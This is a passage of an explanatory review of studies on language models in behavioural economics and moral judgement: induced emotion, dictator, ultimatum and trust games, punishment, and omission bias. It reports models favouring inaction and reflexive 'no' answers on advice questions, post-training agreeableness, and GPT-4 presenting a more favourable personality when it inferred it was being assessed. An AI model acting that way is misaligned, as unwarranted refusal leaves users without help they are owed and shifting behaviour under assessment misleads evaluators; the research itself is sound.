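*Sparks of Rationality* found no loss aversion in reasoning versions of Qwen3 under neutral conditions. It also tested the effects of inducing an emotion, either by prompting the model to pretend to feel it or by steering the model with a vector made from emotional and neutral text. Most of the main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model.

The model chose between a sure amount, from $10 to $100, and a gamble whose average payoff was up to 15 per cent higher or lower. When no emotion was induced, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble was worth more. When prompted to act afraid, even slightly afraid, it almost never gambled. When steered towards fear, it gambled less but still took the payoffs into account, as frightened people do.

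Coin tosses with a possible loss gave a similar result. Stronger steering raised λ from about 1 to about 1.5. A prompt for moderate fear made the model refuse every toss, so λ could not be calculated. The human link between fear and caution about losses therefore seems to exist in the model, but it has little effect on ordinary choices about money.

The model's written reasoning suggests how prompting and steering work. When the larger Qwen3-8B was given the fear prompt and asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it reasoned about what a frightened person would want. Under strong steering, it wrote that it was shaking and then lost track of whether the question called for the better or the worse option. Some of the caution that steering produces may therefore be confusion. Models that reasoned before answering generally chose more consistently than those that didn't, for example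 by giving the same answer when the options were swapped. Induced emotion reduced this consistency only modestly.

Even without an induced emotion, most of the models showed one form of caution. They nearly always preferred a bet with known even odds to one with the same prize and unknown odds. People have this preference too, but less strongly. The models' preference is weak evidence of an inherited safeguard, because choosing the known odds meant giving up nothing, and the test, which used an urn of coloured balls, is a standard textbook example.

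Disgust made the models' moral judgements harsher. When they rated vignettes, such as one about a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it, both the prompt and steering raised their ratings of wrongness and deserved punishment. Disgust also made Qwen3-4B reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Most of the other models did the same, and the researchers suggest this may be because so much has been written about the game and how emotions affect it. The same explanation could apply to the moral ratings, since the models' training data probably includes the early studies linking disgust to harsher judgement.

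In the test closest to avoidance, Qwen3-4B gave the lowest price at which it would sell an everyday object, such as a mug, and the highest price at which it would buy one. Disgust lowers both prices in people, which makes sense if disgusted people want to get rid of what they have and avoid getting anything new.

| Condition | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price |
|---|---|---|
| No induced emotion | $5.17 | $7.89 |
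| Prompt to act disgusted | $3.18 | $4.82 |
| Steering towards disgust | $4.12 | $10.14 |

Even without an induced emotion, the model's selling price was lower than its buying price, the reverse of the endowment effect. The researchers suspect that training models to be helpful leads them to name a fair price instead of a self-interested one. The disgust prompt lowered both prices, as disgust does in people. Steering the model's internal representation of disgust lowered the selling price but raised the buying price by more than $2. If that representation produced avoidance, the buying price should have fallen, so the prompted model may only have predicted how a disgusted person would behave.

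None of these studies tests whether an agent avoids contaminated things. An equivalent of the cockroach experiment would offer an agent something useful and harmless with a disgusting history, and measure how much the agent would give up to avoid it. Shopping for a customer would be a poor test, because an agent that rejected a sterilised second-hand bedpan might only be correctly predicting that the customer would dislike it.

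A better test would use a file that an infected computer once stored, but that a check has since shown to be identical to a safe original. The agent could use this file or spend longer fetching another copy. If it fetched another copy, but readily used an equally well-checked file from an old, uninfected computer, it would be avoiding a file it had no reason to think dangerous or incorrect.

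## Reciprocity, trust and fairness in economic games

Economists have long measured reciprocity with simple games for real money, and researchers have now given many of the same games to language models.

### How reciprocity can evolve

In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how natural selection could favour taking risks to help a stranger. Suppose a drowning man has a one-in-two chance of dying if nobody helps him, and a rescuer who jumps in has a one-in-twenty chance of drowning with him. If the two never meet again, the rescuer has taken a risk for nothing. But if the rescuer later needs saving and the other man returns the favour, each has exchanged a one-in-two chance of dying for a total of about one in ten. The exchange fails if the man who was saved doesn't help in return. Trivers therefore expected selection to favour anger at cheats as well as sympathy and gratitude.

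The standard model of such exchanges is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8 points each | Player 0, partner 10 |
| Player defects | Player 10, partner 0 | 5 points each |

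Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two selfish players get 5 points each when they could have had 8.

Repetition can make cooperation pay. Let w be the chance that another round follows the current one, and suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects and never cooperates again after that. A player who always cooperates expects 8 + 8w + 8w² and so on, which adds up to 8/(1 − w). A player who defects from the start gets 10 once and 5 in every later round, or 10 + 5w/(1 − w) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when

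8/(1 − w) ≥ 10 + 5w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 0.4.

With a 90 per cent chance of another round, cooperating is worth 80 points and defecting 55. With a 20 per cent chance, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 11.25. In general, cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where w is the chance of another round, T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. This argument no longer holds if both players know which round is the last. Selfish players will defect in that round because no others follow, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

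Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that would play the repeated game against each other. Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit for tat won again. It can never outscore its partner in a single match, but it did well with many different partners because it responded to defection at once and resumed cooperating as soon as its partner did. It isn't the best strategy against every set of opponents. If a move occasionally goes wrong, two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds, a cycle that a more forgiving strategy would end.

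Tit for tat is direct reciprocity, in which a player treats a partner as the partner has treated it. Reputation extends this to strangers, who help someone because they know she helps others. Costly punishment means giving something up to make a cheat worse off. It protects the whole group, but only the punisher gives anything up. Plain generosity gives no protection because it doesn't depend on what the other person has done or will do, so a cheat benefits as much as an honest partner does.

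In theory, a preference for fairness can also survive natural selection. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, model players who care about moral principles as well as the material payoffs that determine their reproductive success. A principle is stable if its holders do at least as well as everyone else, even after a few mutants with another principle appear. A preference for equal outcomes is stable in every type of game they consider. Their basic model assumes that players can see each other's principles, which helps this preference survive because players who visibly refuse to tolerate unfairness deter others from treating them unfairly. But a principle so strong that material payoffs stop mattering never leaves the population better off than selfish play would. As evidence that some morality is inborn, Avataneo and colleagues cite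 experiments in which five-month-old babies preferred someone who had helped a puppet to someone who had hindered it.

### Four games

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so the game measures generosity. A selfish dictator would keep everything. In a 2011 meta-analysis, the economist Christoph Engel found that people gave away about 28 per cent on average, though roughly a third gave nothing.

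The ultimatum game lets the recipient refuse the offer, in which case both players get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money, and responders often reject offers below about 20 per cent. Such a rejection is costly punishment, because the responder gives up a small sum to deprive the proposer of a large one.

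In the trust game, a sender gives any part of a sum to a receiver, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish receiver would return nothing, so a selfish sender would send nothing. In practice, senders typically send about half, and receivers return roughly the amount sent, before tripling. Receivers may return money to reciprocate or simply because they are generous.

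In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to put into a shared pot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version with four players, who each receive 20 tokens per round. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. A selfish player contributes nothing, because a contributed token returns only 0.4 to its owner. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20, but one free rider among three full contributors gets 44 and leaves the others with 24. People usually start by contributing about half and give less as the rounds go on, partly because they dislike paying for free riders. When players can pay to punish each other, contributions rise.

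### Fifteen small-scale societies

Most of these results come from students in rich countries. In 2001, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues published results from the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga in the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga almost never rejected an offer, although many were low. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders also turned down offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) says that responders elsewhere sometimes reject very generous offers too, because they find them insincere or manipulative.

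No society matched the prediction that players would act selfishly. People in societies with more market trade and more cooperation in daily work tended to make higher offers. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes that trust also differs between North America, Europe and Africa. Natural selection may have given people the capacity to care about fairness, but culture seems to determine much of what they consider fair and whether they punish unfairness.

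This variation makes "human-like" a vague standard for a model. But most text probably comes from commercial societies, where proposers offer nearly half and responders reject low offers, so a model that had absorbed those habits should do both.

### GPT-4 and its successors as players

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the first large comparison, had two versions of ChatGPT play each role in six games 30 times and compared their choices with those of 88,595 people, mostly students. GPT-4 offered an equal split both as dictator and as ultimatum proposer, but as responder it was often willing to accept a very unequal one. Its most common minimum was $1 out of $100, which fewer than a fifth of people would accept, and its next most common was $50.

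In the first round of a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated 92 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for people. In every session where a chatbot cooperated and its partner defected, the chatbot defected in the next round. However, the chatbots often cooperated again later even if the partner kept defecting, which a player following tit for tat would not do.

Mei and colleagues also drew one choice by GPT-4 and one by a random person, and asked which was more typical of people. GPT-4 won or tied more often than a random person would. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because a program that always made the most common human choice would never lose. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time doesn't reproduce the variation among people.

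Two years later, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated most of the games with four newer models and collected 100 valid answers for each role. The table compares these results with the same human data and includes GPT-4's results from the earlier study.

| Model | Gift as dictator | Lowest offer accepted | Public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
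| GPT-4 | Higher than people's | Usually lower | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Higher | Lower | No reported difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Higher | Not lower | Higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reported difference | Lower | No reported difference |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Higher | Lower | Lower |

GPT-4o accepted $1 in all 100 runs. When Wang and colleagues asked models to choose from a list of options instead of naming any number, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role.

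Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested the generosity of ten open models with a dictator game in the Federal Reserve paper *What Do LLMs Want?* Most models offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little. Ma also found, in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, that giving varied between model families without a clear pattern.

Cook and colleagues then estimated how much each model disliked getting more than the other player. In their formula, a dictator who offers a share p of the pot, up to half, values the result at

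(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p).

The first part is the dictator's own share, and α is the weight on the gap between the two players' shares. Giving away one more percentage point lowers the dictator's share by one point but narrows the gap by two, so it is worthwhile only if α is above 0.5. The paper's human benchmark, converted from its logarithmic scale, is about 0.42. Llama 4 Maverick has an α of 0.17, and the other eight models with estimates range from about 1.5 to 3.7. The exact size of these higher values matters little, because any α above 0.5 makes an equal split the best choice.

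The models' generosity also depended on their role. Llama 4 Scout gave away about 45 per cent when Cook and colleagues asked it to be the dictator, but recommended giving about 1 per cent when they asked it to advise the dictator. If the model applied a general norm of sharing, its advice should have reflected it. Its behaviour looks more like a tendency to claim little for itself and to favour whoever it is helping.

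### Returning trust

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard repay trust, using their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the receiver got triple that amount. In the single-round version, the models returned 23 to 32 per cent of the points they held, while people returned 17 per cent. If the sender passed on all 12 points, the receiver held 48 and had to return a quarter for the sender to break even. At the human rate, the sender would get back only about 8.

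In a second version, the same partners played six rounds. People usually share more when they expect to meet again, because both sides then have a reason to behave well. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more than in the single round, but Bard did not. But the models' reactions to a partner's moves and to changes in the rules looked random rather than stable. High returns that don't depend on the partner's behavior show generosity rather than reciprocity, and a cheat could exploit them indefinitely.

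Ou and colleagues had each model play against itself, writing both players' moves for 30 one-round games, or 5 longer ones, per request. This design probably made reactions harder to find, because the model had no real partner who could cheat it. The human comparison is also narrow, because it comes from 82 women in an earlier experiment on testosterone.

### Whether models give more and punish less

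Three of the five models in the table, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, gave more than people in the dictator game and also accepted worse offers, though Qwen2.5 contributed less than people to the public good. DeepSeek-V3 was also generous but did not accept worse offers, while Llama 3.1 accepted them without being especially generous. The pattern is therefore common in these games but not universal.

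Where the pattern holds, generosity and acceptance may have the same cause. Rejecting a positive offer is the only move in the four games that neither selfishness nor kindness explains. A selfish responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a kind one accepts it because refusing would cost the proposer $99. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices across the games were best predicted by a goal that gives equal weight to its own payoff and its partner's. A model with that goal would never punish a low offer by rejecting it, even if it had learned from text how people punish, because rejection destroys the whole sum.

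Models have learned how people respond to unfairness. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly demanded $50 when asked to act as a legislator, and accepted $1 when asked to act as a mathematician. In tests by Wang and colleagues, assigning a persona made a significant difference in 52 per cent of comparisons for the ultimatum responder, but in only 12.5 per cent for the public goods game. Inducing disgust also made Qwen3-4B reject more unfair offers, as described earlier. These models can therefore play a role that readily rejects unfair offers, but the default assistant often doesn't adopt it.

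The main evidence that language models don't generally punish too little comes from *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated players based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each player watched someone divide 30 points with another person and could give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

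People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment became more expensive. The language models' punishment rate jumped between an even split and one of 16 to 14, then stayed high. Cost generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive. This pattern is close to the overpowering morality that never helps the population in the model by Avataneo and colleagues.

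Some of the severity came from the procedure. Liu and colleagues asked players to rate their feelings before deciding, and a second study showed that asking this increased punishment, more so in three of the models than in people. The points were also imaginary for the models, so they lost nothing real by punishing a cheat. But this was also true in the ultimatum games, where models often declined to punish.

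One difference is that the model itself gets the bad offer in the ultimatum game, while in the punishment game it defends someone else. A helpful assistant might well put up with poor treatment and still object when others suffer it. Different models and prompts could also explain the contrast, since no experiment here put the same model in both positions.

Akata and colleagues found another kind of punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. With the payoffs above, it earned 90 points and its partner 10. Tit for tat would have defected once and then cooperated, giving each player 74 points. If GPT-4 had forgiven its partner at once, it would have earned 72 points and its partner 82.

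This behaviour protected GPT-4 from a partner who kept defecting, but it also meant that GPT-4 exploited a partner who had stopped. Defecting was also in GPT-4's own interest, because the game had a known end and the partner never retaliated. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect only once, it defected in every round. It resumed cooperating after a defection only when they told it that the other player could make mistakes, information that also makes people more forgiving.

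This result is hard to reconcile with that of Mei and colleagues, in which GPT-4 often went back to cooperating with a partner who was still defecting. Mei and colleagues gave the model the instructions that people had received, while Akata and colleagues described only the payoffs, called the options F and J, and limited the answer to one token. If GPT-4 had a stable habit of reciprocity, it should have behaved similarly in both setups.

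GPT-4 also did not respond as people do to the probability of another round, w, on which the value of cooperation depends. Teo found something similar in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They contributed more to the public good when the game had no fixed end, but did not contribute less in a round they knew was the last. Their contributions also stayed level or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's fall. This may be partly because the models played in groups of their own kind and met few free riders. But Teo also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, that found a collapse into defection in the last round.

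Models can punish harshly, and sometimes do, so the evidence doesn't support the simple claim that they learn generosity but not punishment. However, they don't seem to adjust punishment as humans do to the size of the offence, the cost of punishing and the partner's later behaviour. The newest models in the comparisons described here date from 2025, so current assistants could be better or worse.

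### Agreeableness as a rival explanation

Post-training could produce much of this pattern without any inherited generosity. Human raters tend to prefer polite and accommodating answers, and learning to please them might lead a model to share money and accept bad offers, just as it leads the model to apologise too much. Cook and colleagues favour this explanation, citing research in which GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing and emotionally stable when it could infer that someone was assessing its personality.

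In Teo's comparison, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 contributed more at the start of the public goods game than the base versions did. The difference was about 12 per cent of the endowment, with other settings equal. Post-training therefore seems to add generosity, at least in this family of models.

Agreeableness doesn't explain all of these results. Gemma 3 was also fully trained as an assistant, yet it offered nothing and justified this as rational self-interest. GPT-4's refusal to forgive wasn't agreeable either. Agreeableness better explains harsh punishment of a selfish stranger, because taking the victim's side makes a good impression.

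Another source of fair offers is research on these games that the models memorised in training. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified a dictator offer of 40 per cent by writing that offers of 40 to 50 per cent "are commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. But in the game used by Cook and colleagues, the dictator kept the whole pot if the other player refused, so the model had apparently confused it with the more famous ultimatum game.

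To hide the experiment, the researchers described the same payoffs as a currency trade, in which a trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount. Offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The models may have offered less partly because they no longer recognised the game. But few people would think fairness requires giving such a buyer a discount, so a person of normal generosity would probably have offered nothing too.

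Testing a base model and the assistant built on it with the same low offers in an unfamiliar story would separate these explanations more cleanly. If the base model rejected the offers and the assistant accepted them, post-training would have removed a human safeguard. If both accepted, the base model probably never learned the safeguard from the text, or the story failed to evoke it.

### Retaliation by a deployed model

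It is sensible to train a model to stay helpful when a user is rude, because few users would want an assistant that held a grudge against them, and the model has little to protect in an ordinary conversation. But when the model deals with other parties on the user's behalf, its patience with them costs the user money.

Suppose an agent is buying a machine for its user. The machine is worth $100 to the user and costs the seller $60 to make, so any price in between leaves both sides better off. If the seller knows that the agent will accept any such price, it can charge $99 and leave the user with a gain of $1. If the seller knows that the agent will refuse anything above $80, it has a reason to offer $80. But if the seller doesn't believe the threat and asks for more, the agent has to give up a profitable deal to carry it out, and the user bears the loss.

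People already treat machines as easier to exploit in some ways. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), proposers offered less in the ultimatum game when they knew that an AI would decide for the responder. People were also less likely to trust an AI (62 per cent) than a person (73 per cent). An AI agent that accepts every offer would confirm the proposers' guess that they can offer it less.

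The public doesn't seem to object to an agent that refuses unfair terms. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it was to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, their ratings did not differ significantly between a person who rejected an offer and a language model that did so on someone's behalf. However, the participants were judging a game over a small sum, so the result may not apply to an agent whose refusal loses them a contract.

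The kinds of punishment found in models would also cause trouble in business. An agent that punished a split of 16 to 14 as readily as a much worse one would lose good deals over small inequalities. One that never forgave would permanently stop cooperating after an honest mistake. If two such unforgiving agents each made a mistaken hostile move in 1 per cent of rounds, they would have about a 13 per cent chance of still cooperating after 100 rounds. Tit for tat would let them recover after some mistakes, and a slightly more forgiving rule would do better.

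An agent can often protect its user without hurting anyone, by dealing with someone else or asking the user before it accepts poor terms. Giving up the user's money to punish a cheat may deter future cheating, but much of the benefit goes to the cheat's other customers, so the user should decide whether to pay for it.

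## Omission bias: judging harmful acts worse than harmful inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children, and participants gave the highest death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 would make the child safer, but many people set a much lower limit. The reluctant participants tolerated about 5 deaths per 10,000 on average. A parent with that limit would turn down a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000, raising the child's risk of dying by two-thirds.

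People judge others in the same way. In a story from a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He either recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to, or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Many participants thought recommending the dish was worse than saying nothing, although the intention and the result were the same.

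Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* combined 21 samples and found that harmful acts were judged worse than harmful inaction by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. If the judgements follow a bell curve, the typical judgement of an act is harsher than about 79 per cent of judgements of inaction. Individual findings vary a good deal, and the true average could plausibly be from 0.52 to 1.09.

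### Similar tendencies

Status quo bias is a preference for things as they are. Like omission bias, it usually favours inaction, but not when a change will happen unless someone stops it. Suppose a hospital will move a patient to a new drug next week unless her doctor objects, and both drugs have equally dangerous side effects. Status quo bias would lead the doctor to object, while omission bias would lead the doctor to let the switch happen, because any harm from the old drug after an objection would result from the doctor's own action.

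Many philosophers hold that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it, so it is wrong to kill one person to save five. This doctrine mainly restricts harming one person for the sake of others. It doesn't justify a parent's refusal to vaccinate a child, because the child who bears the risk also gets the larger benefit.

Aversion to irreversible loss can also favour action. For example, a patient might have an infected finger that she will lose unless she takes an antibiotic, which may give her a temporary rash. A doctor who wants to avoid permanent losses would prescribe the antibiotic, but one with a strong omission bias might not, because the doctor would have caused the rash.

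### The aversion to performing harmful acts

Part of the human tendency may be emotional. In 2012 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and his colleagues had people perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Although the participants knew that nobody would be hurt, their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else perform such acts or made equally strenuous harmless movements. In a related experiment, people whose blood vessels reacted more strongly were less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma.

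Concern for a victim can't easily explain this, because there was no victim and watching the act had a weaker effect than performing it. The aversion seems to be to performing the act itself, and it persists when people know the act is harmless, much as people dislike juice that has touched a sterilised cockroach.

This fits an evolved origin but does little to establish one. The participants were adults who had spent years learning what guns do, and nobody could have inherited a fear of guns. Selection might have produced a general aversion to violence, which people then learn to associate with particular objects. It might also have favoured avoiding blame, since an act is easier to trace to a person than a failure to act, and an attacker risks revenge, but people can learn both of these things from experience. The case for an evolved origin is weaker here than for disgust, because other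 animals show behaviour similar to disgust.

An aversion to violence also does not fully explain the reluctance to vaccinate, because vaccinating does not resemble an attack. A language model could learn from text that people hesitate to pull a trigger and that they blame those who act more than those who stand by, but it would not acquire the bodily reaction.

### Models facing moral dilemmas

The main comparison of people and models is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative American sample and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models either advised someone or answered as a person would. Thirteen dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. The other nine set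 self-interest against the good of a group, as when residents decide whether to save water in a drought.

In the dilemmas about moral rules, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than the participants. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that one hates but that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it didn't. If both kinds of question count equally, the models chose inaction about 75 per cent of the time and people about 50 per cent. The models also chose the altruistic option about 75 per cent of the time, so they favoured inaction about as strongly as altruism.

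Cheung and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas and tested another 474 people. They found a different problem in most of the models, which tended to answer "no" whatever the question. For example, someone on an important call might ask whether to leave it to help a roommate, or whether to stay on it. A model that prefers inaction should answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, so a model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

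A third study, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. According to 404 Media, changing the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models again favoured inaction. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the human participants did not clearly show either bias on these questions. If so, "amplified" doesn't quite describe the models' behaviour here, because there was little human bias to amplify.

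### What a "no" means

As with loss aversion, a tendency to answer "no" can look like omission bias if a test only asks whether to act. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, broke this tendency down using ten recent models and 20 dilemmas, some of them from Cheung and colleagues. Huang asked each model both whether it approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, swapped the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The effects are on a scale from −1, the strongest possible pull towards "no", to +1.

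Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall bias, at −0.91, when it answered without reasoning first. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the position of the options for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for a negative verdict, so the bias came from the wording and position of the options rather than a reluctance to endorse anything.

GPT-5.6-Luna's overall bias was only −0.08, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing (+0.42). A test with questions only about acting would make such a model look more willing to act than it is.

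Braun (2025, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*) reports a lean towards "no" on questions that mostly have nothing to do with morality, such as whether a contract clause is valid. That would make the habit very general, but his counts don't support it. He asked five models whether they agreed with a statement and, separately, whether they disagreed with it. A consistent model would say "no" to exactly one of these questions, or half the time. In English, GPT-4o said "no" 51 per cent of the time and the other four models between 35 and 40 per cent. All five did reject the statement more often than they rejected the same answer when it was one of two named options. That could be a lean towards rejecting things, or a preference for the first of the two options, which was always the one the statement described.

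Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". To address this, Huang lets the model state its decision in its own words and has another model classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers, and the decisions matched the models' numerical ratings of the same options well.

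### The OMIT benchmark

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, test omission bias on a larger scale. They object that Cheung and colleagues relied on 13 dilemmas from research on people, covered only the conflict between good outcomes and moral rules, tested few model families and did not try to reduce the bias.

Each OMIT scenario has two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who wants it to live should answer the reverse. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias.

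Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 680 difficult scenarios from an earlier collection as pairs, of which 657 were usable. A smaller model answered each pair as five moral philosophers, such as a utilitarian and a follower of Kant. The researchers kept the 218 pairs in which at least two of these philosophers consistently favored opposite outcomes. The table shows, in percentages, how thirteen models answered those pairs.

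| Model | Inaction in both | Action in both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25 | 2 | 73 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22 | 2 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | <1 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 15 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
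| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 9 | 85 |

Ten of the thirteen models lean towards inaction, and three lean slightly or clearly towards action. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model less often chose inaction in both versions. Selecting the scenarios raised the rates. The eight models in the main evaluation chose inaction in both versions for an average of 30 per cent of the selected pairs, but only about 17 per cent of a random sample of all usable pairs.

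OMIT has no human comparison, so it can't show whether any of these models is more biased than people. It also lacks a control that Cheung and colleagues used. "No" means inaction in both versions of every scenario, so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question gets a high score for omission bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a strong tendency to answer "no" in Huang's tests, which might explain much of its 18 per cent rate. GPT-4o, which has the lowest rate, was also the only model without that tendency in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the study by Cheung and colleagues. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in half the cases, so that "yes" means inaction, would separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no".

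Some double refusals are also reasonable. A person who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it might decline to order the deer's death and still not feel obliged to prevent it. It can also be reasonable to treat the default as evidence. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but wouldn't arrange the same operation for the same patient. But if a surgeon has already scheduled it, someone competent presumably thought it worthwhile.

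Lee and colleagues then tried four prompts on the eight main models. Telling the models to think step by step cut the average rate of inaction in both versions from 30 to 14 per cent, and having them state a moral principle first cut it to 21. The other two prompts asked for a tentative answer first, and both raised the rate. It rose to 40 per cent when the models then had to give the best case against their answer, and to 57 when they had to imagine the situation with the default reversed.

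They suggest that a model that answers early then justifies that answer. This fits the averages, but stating a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's figure from 49 to 90 per cent. The successful prompts also replaced some inaction with excessive action. When Gemma 3 12B thought step by step, its rate of inaction in both versions fell from 55 to 10 per cent, while its rate of action in both rose from 1 to 23 per cent.

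### Human tendency or trained habit

Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the models' biases. According to Dolan, the chat version was strongly biased towards inaction and towards answering "no". The base model showed neither bias, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from fine-tuning the model for use as a chatbot.

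This is the best evidence available on the question, but it covers one family of models. A base model that often misunderstood the question would answer almost at random and so show no bias in either direction. Centaur partly answers this objection, because it was trained to respond to experimental questions as people do. But if people have a sizeable omission bias, a model that imitates them well should show one too. Either people's bias was small on these dilemmas, or Centaur's training included too little that resembled them.

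The kind of inaction that models prefer also suggests a trained habit. Human omission bias concerns harmful acts, and Cushman's participants reacted less to harmless movements. According to Dolan, the models in the first study favoured inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Leaving a job also harms nobody in the way that firing a gun does. The models' preference looks more like a general reluctance to recommend change than like human omission bias. A developer could easily produce this reluctance, because a chatbot attracts more blame for advising a drastic step than for advising against one.

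Human omission bias may still have contributed through the people who rate answers. A rater who minds deaths from a vaccine more than deaths from the disease would rate advice to wait higher than advice to vaccinate. The model would then learn the bias from these ratings rather than from the pretraining text.

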